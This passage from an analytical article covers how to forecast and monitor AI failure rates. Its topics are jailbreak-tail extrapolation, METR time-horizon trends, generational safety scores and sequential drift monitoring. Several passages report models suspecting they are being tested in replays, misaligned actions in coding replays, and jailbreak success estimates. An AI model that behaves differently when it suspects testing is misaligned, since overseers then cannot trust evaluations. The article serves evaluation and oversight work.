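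A reply to the forum summary suggests that models start to suspect they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in real use as well as in replays. If so, this suspicion occurs mostly in the situations where agents are most likely to do something drastic, and a low average rate of suspicion could hide a much higher rate in those situations.

### Failures too rare to sample

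OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure with that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 200,000. In a service with ten million conversations a week, it would occur 50 times a week.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get information from queries that have not yet produced a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The elicitation probability of a query $x$ is the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour:

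$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{a reply to } x \text{ shows the behaviour})$$

A tester can estimate the probability that a query produces a particular behaviour by sampling many replies to that query. If the behaviour is a specific text, the tester can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, even when the text appears in only one in a million replies.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the failure probability exceeded by only one query in $n$, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ queries. The method forecasts $Q_p(n)$ for an $n$ much larger than the number of queries tested.

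First it puts the probabilities on a new scale, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory shows that the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ is close to a straight line when $\psi$ is large:

$$\log \Pr(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving gives

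$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}\big)$$

Suppose the company tries 1,000 jailbreak attempts on its new model and none succeeds. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the tenth riskiest has one in a million, and the eight between them lie on the line. Then $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.5$. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log Q_p$ by two thirds, which gives these forecasts:

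| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A query that works 1.7% of the time is a serious problem, because an attacker who sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. No query in the test was nearly as dangerous.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the riskiest of the 1,000 had a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, refitting the line would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 14%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and their method gives no uncertainty interval for its forecasts.

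The researchers tested the method on four Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the tail on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

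| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. The tail fit was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For a safety limit, an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake.

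For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that contained the key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would work more than half the time. The researchers also tried ordinary system prompts in place of attacks, with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecasts.

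All these tests extrapolate by a factor of 1,000 at most. Jones and colleagues assume that the distribution of queries stays fixed and only their number grows, so they forecast over a number of queries rather than a period of time. Their tests meet this assumption by construction, because the test queries and the later ones came from the same generator. The company can use the method to forecast failures if its traffic grows tenfold with the same mix of users, but the method cannot account for a new jailbreak in March, because nothing like it was in the January sample.

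### Combining replay with tail extrapolation

The two methods can be combined. Deployment simulation supplies the representative queries that tail extrapolation needs, and tail extrapolation covers failures too rare to occur in the simulated conversations. The company could replay recent conversations, estimate an elicitation probability for each one, and extrapolate the tail of those probabilities to the number of conversations it expects before June.

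The main obstacle is the number of replies needed. Sampling 100 replies to each of 200,000 conversations means generating 20 million replies, and 100 replies can't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero. In ordinary traffic, nearly every estimate would be zero, leaving too few points to fit a line. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, and steering the sampling towards harmful replies, then correcting for that bias. Errors in the replay would also affect the forecast. If the environment makes a failure 21 times too rare, the tail will be fitted to probabilities that are too low.

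Williams and colleagues propose the simpler approach of sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, and the company replays 100,000 from that group and 100,000 from the rest. If it finds 10 failures among the risky ones and none among the rest, it estimates an overall failure rate of one in a million. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would probably have contained no failures.

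A certificate needs an upper bound, however, and the extra sampling does not help provide one. The other conversations make up 99% of traffic, and finding no failures in 100,000 of them excludes, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 33,000 for that group. A random sample of 200,000 conversations with no failures would give a tighter bound, about one in 67,000. To claim a bound near one in a million, the company has to assume that its classifier marks nearly all the conversations in which the model could fail.

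The tail forecast can allow for some drift if the issuer sets a limit on how much more common any kind of conversation can become, as in the earlier bound for old chat prompts. If that limit is a factor of $c$, the worst case after $n$ conversations is no higher than the old forecast for $cn$ conversations. In the jailbreak example, if no kind of attack could become more than ten times as common, the company should plan for 6.5% at 100,000 queries instead of 1.7%. Like the earlier bound, this one fails for kinds of conversation that the sample does not contain.

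## Projecting trends from one model generation to the next

Replaying conversations requires a finished model, but some claims are about models that don't exist yet. A regulator might ask whether any model released in the next six months will be able to carry out a computer break-in that takes a skilled person two weeks. The only evidence is how earlier models scored, so the forecaster plots those scores against release dates and extends the curve.

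METR, the organisation that asked maintainers to review AI-written code, keeps the best-known record of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much faster than a person would.

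### How METR fits the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, $\ell$. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

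$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(\ell/h)^{\beta}}$$

The horizon $h$ is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The right success rate for a danger threshold depends on the harm. For example, an attacker who can keep trying might accept a 10% success rate. According to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds and a 10% horizon of about 34 hours.

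Retries help less than the curve suggests, though. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again could help only with that last group.

The second step is a regression on time, like the one for monthly failure rates, but with the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log_2 h(t) = a + \frac{t}{d}$$

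Here $t$ is the model's release date and $d$ is the doubling time. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that this exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth had not slowed and small differences in the data would have produced very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it doesn't rule one out.

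### From seven months to 3.6

In 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Estimates from shorter periods showed faster growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

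The choice of rate makes a large difference within a single evaluation cycle. Starting from 27 hours:

| Doubling time | Horizon after 6 months | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 86 hours | 272 hours | 6.8 months |
| 135 days | 69 hours | 176 hours | 8.4 months |
| 7 months | 49 hours | 89 hours | 13.2 months |

A long-run average growth rate has the same weakness as a historical average of failure rates. If growth has sped up, the average includes years that no longer resemble the present. This error matters more for growth rates because growth compounds. If the faster rate continues, a forecast that uses the slower one will be too low by a factor of 1.75 after six months and 3.1 after a year.

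The latest growth rate may also be the wrong one to project. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, but those measures focused mainly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained models heavily. If a one-time expansion of that training caused the acceleration, growth could slow again.

Growth could also speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI doing AI research. If each model speeds up work on its successor, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and even a 3.6-month trend will underestimate growth. The horizons measured so far are compatible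 with either future, so a forecaster should give results for several doubling times.

### How well METR can measure the horizon

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on its 2026 task set were unreliable. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, and in February METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer set with harder tasks.

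Choices in the analysis also matter more for models near the top of a task set. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. An error that is larger for newer models changes the slope of the trend line, so it affects the doubling time as well as the latest point.

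*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, suggests that the doubling time is nonetheless more robust than the horizons themselves. It allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons take more than four months to grow by that factor. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

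Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly, so going from 3 to 30 minutes added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The frontier time horizon had already reached about an hour by March 2025, so the flat stretch cannot explain the faster doubling since then. But it does make the older part of the record a poor guide to how much harder each further doubling will be.

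Most jobs are also less tidy than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may arise because Naam used horizons inferred from a general capability index instead of METR's direct measurements.

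Which figure matters depends on the threshold. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so it is more like METR's tasks than like ordinary office work. A threshold for research judgment needs a different record, which hardly exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations. METR staff rated a newer model, Opus 5.5, as borderline above the bar, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Two grades on a rough scale show improvement but give no growth rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

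### How large a safety margin has to be

Suppose a regulator considers models dangerous once their horizon reaches $T$, and tests the frontier every $\tau$ months. For the trend to stay below the threshold until the next test, the latest measured horizon must satisfy

$$h \le \frac{T}{2^{\tau/d}}$$

With six months between tests, the margin $2^{\tau/d}$ is 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months and 3.2 if it is 3.6 months. For a hypothetical threshold of 100 hours, the regulator should act at 55 hours in the first case and 31 hours in the second. A margin set in 2025 from the long-run trend would be far too small at the faster rate, even with the same test and threshold.

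Today's best public model, at 27 hours, would pass on either assumption, but only just on the faster one. METR needs at least one to two weeks, and often longer, to evaluate a model, and it skips some releases. If results arrive a month after a model's release, the margin has to cover seven months instead of six. That lowers the limit to 26 hours, so the 27-hour model would fail.

Capability can also jump from one model to the next. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, when even a doubling time of 3.6 months would give only 1.6. Allowing for another jump this far above the trend would lower the limit for six-monthly tests from 31 hours to about 21. The jump may be partly measurement error, since the interval for Opus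 4.6 was wide, but the regulator has to allow for that error too.

The margin also needs the 2.3-fold allowance for human completion times if the threshold came from an expert's estimate of how long an attack takes a real team. If the regulator instead set the threshold by looking at what models could do when they scored 100 hours on the same tasks, the allowance is unnecessary because an error common to both figures cancels. Applying the allowance on top of the basic margin would lower the limit to 14 hours, which several public models have probably passed.

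### Forecasts that can now be checked

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR's tasks would show at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

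By late November the figure was 27 hours. The January forecast was close, and the March revision looks nearly four times too high. The comparison is not exact, because Cotra warned that METR might be unable to measure the true horizon by then, and the tasks have changed since. Still, the revision shows how much a single noisy measurement can move a forecast. One result inside a 60% interval is weak evidence that the interval was the right width.

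A small backtest with the published figures shows the same problem:

| Starting point | Target | Forecast at 7 months | Forecast at 135 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025, 2.3 hours | February 2026 | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 12 hours |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, 12 hours | November 2026 | 31 hours | 53 hours | 27 hours |

Both forecasts were too low for February and too high for November, by factors of up to three. If the 12-hour figure was too high, that would explain errors in both rows. The move to harder tasks could also have lowered the last measurement. The February and November figures alone give a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's 3.6. A growth rate has to come from many models scored on the same tasks.

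Two forecasts of faster progress in 2025 were too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes that month. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August. Aaron Staley pointed out in tdo's thread that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. That increase was about half of what the scenario had predicted.

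OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench found so many faulty tests that the highest fair score was probably about 84%, slightly below what the scenario predicted. A horizon in hours can keep doubling as long as METR adds longer tasks, but a percentage score has a ceiling. A forecaster can keep the projected score $s$ below 100% by fitting the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, but this doesn't account for the 84% ceiling, which only an audit of the tasks can find.

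### Safety scores from one release to the next

Capability scores tend to rise from one model generation to the next, but *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no such regularity in the safety scores of open models. The study ran twelve models, three successive generations from each of four release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), on five tests covering truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and needless refusals. Each test had 200 questions and was run with three styles of prompt, for a total of 180 evaluations.

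Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. Under a reference model that treats the samples as independent, chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. The newer model scored worse in 47.5% of cases. On every test, at least half of the releases would have switched between pass and fail if a buyer had set the pass mark at the median score.

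Their published scores also allow a direct check on projection. For each of the 20 combinations of line and test, one can forecast the third generation from the first two:

| Forecast for the third generation | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same score as the second generation | 8.6 points |
| Average of the first two | 9.3 points |
| Straight line through the first two | 11.5 points |

Extending a straight line through the last two scores gave the worst predictions. It was more accurate than simply reusing the previous score in only 6 of the 20 cases. The score moved in the same direction both times in 9 cases, about what chance would give. On the truthfulness test, Qwen rose from 42.5% to 51.3%. The line projected 60.1% for the next model, but the actual score was 24.7%. Two scores are a poor basis for projecting a trend, but a company deciding whether to trust a developer's next release rarely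 has many more.

Rankings were no more reliable. The average rank correlation between one generation and the next was −0.10, which random reordering could easily produce ($p = 0.54$). With only four lines, though, the test has little power, and a moderately stable ranking could give the same result.

The study's other limits affect how widely the 8-point figure applies. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues ran all the models in a compressed 4-bit form. They altered the standard versions of four of the five tests, and two of those four relied on labels derived by rule. They also cut replies off at 64 tokens, even for the prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. A newer model that writes longer replies could lose points that way without being less truthful, though the researchers could extract an answer from nearly all replies. Fan and colleagues do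 not extend the result to larger models or commercial services, and they decline to use it to estimate how many months a score remains valid.

Within those limits, the data give a rough idea of how wide a successor's interval should be. If we forecast that each model will score the same as its predecessor, the 40 changes are that forecast's past errors, and split conformal prediction gives a one-sided 95% bound of 22 points, the second-largest fall. The two largest falls both come from the same Qwen release, so the bound rests on very little evidence. But a much tighter bound would be hard to justify for a similar open model before testing it.

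### Average alignment scores and rare failures

The trend looks much more regular among the most capable models. In January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic published a chart in which newer frontier models scored better on alignment in Petri, the company's auditing tool. Sheahan and Carroll plotted their own scores for 15 models from four developers over time and found a similar trend. Replacing their judge, an OpenAI model, with an older OpenAI model changed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, although both judges could share a preference for OpenAI's models.

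The average across developers can rise steadily even when each developer's results change erratically from one model to the next. In Fan and colleagues' data, the average score of four model lines on one bias test rose from 41% to 52% to 58%, but Qwen gained 24 points and then lost 22, while Gemma barely moved before gaining 35. Projecting the average would have given a roughly correct score for the group but a badly wrong one for Qwen or Gemma. Leike's chart is therefore better evidence that the field is improving than that a particular developer's next model will be safer than its last.

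The average is even weaker evidence about rare, severe failures. An old model might have some fault in 10% of its replies, including a severe failure in one of every 100,000 replies. Its successor might have faults in only 5%, but a severe failure in one of every 10,000 replies. On a test of 10,000 prompts, flagged replies would fall from about 1,000 to 500, which would look like a large improvement. Severe failures would be ten times as common, yet the test would have a 37% chance of containing none.

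Petri is designed to avoid this by building scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, so its scores could reveal more about severe failures than a sample of ordinary chats does. But its ranking nearly matched the one Sheahan and Carroll got from ordinary chats, which could mean that Petri, too, mostly detects common faults. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that common and severe failures may share causes, so that a model with fewer of one has fewer of the other, but they leave open which explanation is right.

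The little direct evidence about severe failures does not show a steady decline. In OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, the rate of seriously misaligned actions rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell by about half with GPT-6 Astra. These results are not enough to project a trend in either direction. To find out whether average scores predict severe failures, researchers would need average scores and severe failure rates for a dozen or more models, with enough risky conversations to measure those rates.

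### Which trends can bear a projection

Of these measures, only the time horizon on checkable technical tasks has a record steady enough to extend. It has risen since 2019, and its estimated doubling time changes little under reasonable changes to the analysis. But its growth rate has roughly doubled, and forecasts six to nine months ahead have missed by up to a factor of three. An issuer could reasonably use the trend for the next evaluation cycle, using the faster rate to set the margin and adding an allowance for jumps. A projection two years ahead would depend almost entirely on the assumed doubling time. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about 290 hours, while 3.6 months gives about 2,700.

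Safety scores may lack such a trend because developers do not consistently push them in one direction, as they do with the length of tasks a model can finish. A safety score often reflects a compromise, as when a model that refuses fewer harmless requests also lets through more harmful ones, and a developer can balance the two differently in each release. To predict a successor's safety score, the issuer should start from the current model's score with a wide interval, and withhold the certificate until somebody has tested the new model.

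## Checking the forecast against live data after release

Once the chat assistant is in service, the company can check its certificate against real traffic. It grades a random sample of 10,000 conversations a week, so the measured failure rate varies by about 0.05 percentage points by chance. One week at 0.32% therefore does not prove that the true rate is above the 0.3% limit. The company could run a significance test every week and raise an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level.

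Suppose the true rate never changes and sits exactly at the limit. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of independent weekly tests is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

If an independent 5% test is run each week for the certificate's 20 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation for a Python monitoring library, calls this problem peeking. Tests that reuse earlier data are not independent, so their false alarms still build up, but more slowly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated peeking by recomputing a standard 90% lower bound as data arrived. The share of runs with a false alarm soon passed the 10% that such a bound allows. According to *Who Drifted* (2026), standard industry practice is to run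 a 5% test on a rolling window after every new observation.

The company could divide the 5% among 52 tests and run each at about 0.1%. That controls false alarms, but when each test reuses the data from earlier weeks, the correction is stricter than necessary and real problems take longer to detect.

### Betting against the certificate

A better test treats monitoring as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is above 0.3%. The gambler loses 0.2% of their money after each conversation without a failure, and their money is multiplied by 5/3 after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 0.3%, the gains and losses balance on average. If the true rate is lower, the gambler tends to lose money.

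A result called Ville's inequality limits how lucky the gambler can get. In a game that is fair or unfavourable, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. The company can therefore check the gambler's money after every conversation, raise an alarm at $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. In general, the gambler's wealth after $t$ conversations is

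$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is the limit, and $\lambda_i$ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing conversation $i$. The stake in the example is about 0.67.

If the failure rate rises to 0.5% on the first day, this gambler needs about 5,400 conversations on average to reach $20, or roughly half a week of grading. But the stake suits a rate of 0.5% and can work badly at a lower rate that is still over the limit, such as 0.35%. Each bet is then slightly profitable on average, but because gains and losses compound, the gambler's money still tends to shrink over a long run of conversations, and the alarm may never go off. Practical methods avoid this by adjusting the stake to past results or by averaging over gamblers with different stakes.

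The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a range of failure rates that the company updates after each conversation. The range contains every rate against which such a gambler has not yet reached $20. With 95% probability, it contains the true rate at every update, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has that probability only at a sample size chosen in advance.

### Raising an alarm only for harmful drift

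The topics of conversations change constantly, and an alarm at every change would be useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether performance has become worse by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper bound $U_S$ on the failure rate under the original conditions and keep updating a lower bound $L_t$ on the live rate. The alarm sounds when

$$L_t > U_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

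The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, where $\delta_S$ is the chance that the upper bound is wrong and $\delta_T$ is the chance that any of the lower bounds in the sequence is wrong. Suppose the company found a 0.2% failure rate in 100,000 test conversations, which gives an upper bound of about 0.23%. A tolerance of 0.07 percentage points then puts the alarm line at 0.3%. The company could also use a fixed limit that doesn't depend on $U_S$.

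Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred some images, shifted others sideways and drew zigzags over the rest. Only the sideways shift consistently set off the alarm, although to a person it looks the least harmful of the three. They also added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

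Another tested method looks for any departure from independent, identically distributed data. It responded similarly to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. It also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first day, because nothing changed afterwards.

### How an average since release hides a recent decline

When conditions keep changing, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the running risk, the average failure rate since release. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.2% of conversations for 15 weeks and in 0.5% for the next five. The 20-week average is 0.275%, so even a monitor that measured the running risk exactly would raise no alarm during the five weeks when the current failure rate was over the limit. GLIDE warns that this delay grows with the length of the stable period before the change.

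An average over only the last four weeks would exceed 0.3% in the second bad week. But the company would then be testing a new window every week, so it would have to divide its 5% chance of a false alarm among the windows. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a fresh test every week and raising an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 weeks. To guarantee ten years, each test's chance has to be about 0.2%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) compares a range built forwards from release with one built backwards from the latest data, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The expected delay is shorter when the change is more harmful.

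*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting test to monitor the current failure rate. The null hypothesis is that the rate has been within the limit at every moment, so five weeks above the limit count as evidence against it even if the average since release is within the limit.

A long good period can still delay the alarm. After ten weeks at 0.2%, the gambler with a fixed stake would have almost nothing left and would need about 18 weeks at 0.5% to get back to $1. Timans and colleagues set the stake to zero while the observed average is below the limit, which stops the losses, and use a sliding window so that the average responds sooner. Shorter windows react faster but can raise more false alarms. Even with these changes, the method's worst-case delay grows the later the change comes.

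The method was tested on satellite images, with a model trained on 11 years of data and monitored on the following five. It had the shortest delays of the methods that control false alarms. Simply comparing the running average with the limit was faster but rejected some settings too early.

### Combining human labels with automatic grades

All of this assumes the grades are right. If the company trusts only human reviewers and they label 500 conversations a week, labeling the 5,400 conversations in the betting example takes 11 weeks. An automatic grader can score far more, but its mistakes bias the result.

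Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In each period, people label $n$ conversations and the automatic grader scores those as well as $N$ others. If $y$ is a human label and $\tilde y$ an automatic one, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat R = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \eta\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}\tilde y_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde y_i\right)$$

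The bracketed term corrects for a human-labelled sample that is unusual by chance. Suppose reviewers find failures in 0.3% of 1,000 conversations, while the automatic grader flags 0.6% of those and 0.5% of 10,000 others, so the reviewers' sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than average. With $\eta = 0.5$, the estimate is $0.3 + 0.5(0.5 - 0.6) = 0.25\%$. A grader that flags too many conversations raises both of its flag rates by the same expected amount, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is.

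The weight $\eta$ determines how much the automatic grades help. If the grader catches every real failure but also flags an equal number of harmless conversations, a weight of 0.5 cuts the estimate's variance almost in half, as would nearly doubling the number of human labels. A weight of 1 would make the estimate slightly noisier than one based on human labels alone. Zhang and colleagues choose the weight using data from earlier periods, because choosing it from the current data could bias the estimate.

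They average these estimates since release and apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is again at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, however good or bad the automatic grader is. The method needs humans to label a random sample of the same traffic in every period. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the monitor detects real harm. A poor grader can even slow detection, because the method must allow for estimates below 0 or above 1.

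In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answers questions. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the running risk passed the limit at step 280. Each step supplied one true label and 15 labels from an automatic grader. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The table shows when the alarm came, on average, with different automatic graders, from weakest to strongest.

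| Automatic grader | Fixed weight of 1 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Using GPT-4.1 as the grader shortened the delay after the crossing from about 250 steps to 170, while the weakest grader with a fixed weight barely shortened it. The crossing itself came 80 steps after the harder questions arrived, because the running risk includes the good period before them. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments, and a company that wants 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

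On an image task, the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with both kinds of label and step 800 with true labels alone. A method that used no labels from live data never raised an alarm.

### Late labels and changing graders

Labels sometimes arrive too late to reveal a decline in performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls from 0.78 to below 0.70. With immediate labels, a detector raised an alert shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps of 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never raised an alert during the simulation. Monitoring the inputs did not help, because checking 22 features at every step produced occasional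 alerts even before anything had changed.

Early substitutes for the true outcome can shorten the wait. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using 30-day hospital readmission in place of a 90-day outcome, but warn that such substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time.

An automatic grader can also change. The company promised to keep using its January grader, but if that grader is a language model reached through another company's API, the provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* uses a fixed set of examples that people labelled before monitoring began to separate changes in the grader from changes in the assistant. The current grader keeps rescoring these examples, and a second betting test monitors the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels. Changes in the assistant cannot affect that gap, because the examples never change.

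The company needs the fixed set to check whether the grader has changed on January's examples. It also needs fresh human labels to check whether an unchanged grader is still accurate on June's conversations, which may be about different things. The fresh labels are a valid test only if the reviewers still apply the January policy.

### Small groups and rare failures

An overall average can also hide harm to a small group, as Dolin and colleagues point out for patients. Suppose 2% of the assistant's conversations are with teenagers, and the failure rate for them rises from 0.2% to 3%. The overall rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.256%, so the monitor doesn't detect the change.

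A separate test for each group would catch this. If the company divides its 5% among 20 groups, each gambler has to reach $400 instead of $20, which takes about twice as many conversations. With a well-chosen stake, a test for teenagers would need about 140 of their conversations on average. The company gets that many automatic grades for teenagers in a week. But if reviewers label 500 conversations a week across all groups, only ten are from teenagers, so the test would take about 14 weeks with human labels. The company would do better to sample more heavily from the small groups it worries about.

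Rare failures are harder to detect. Suppose the limit is one severe failure in a million conversations and the true rate is ten in a million. Even with the best stake, the betting test needs about 214,000 graded conversations on average, which takes 21 weeks at 10,000 a week. If the service handles ten million conversations a week, more than 2,000 severe failures will have happened by then. Grading more of the risky conversations would shorten the wait, but as with the replays before release, the result would depend on the classifier that picks them.

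### Deciding what to do after an alarm

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible responses to an alarm: recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review, or suspending a feature. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a controller that chooses the response automatically. It estimates the kind of drift from unlabelled data, then weighs each action's expected benefit against its cost, such as 12 units for retraining or 1.5 for returning to an earlier version.

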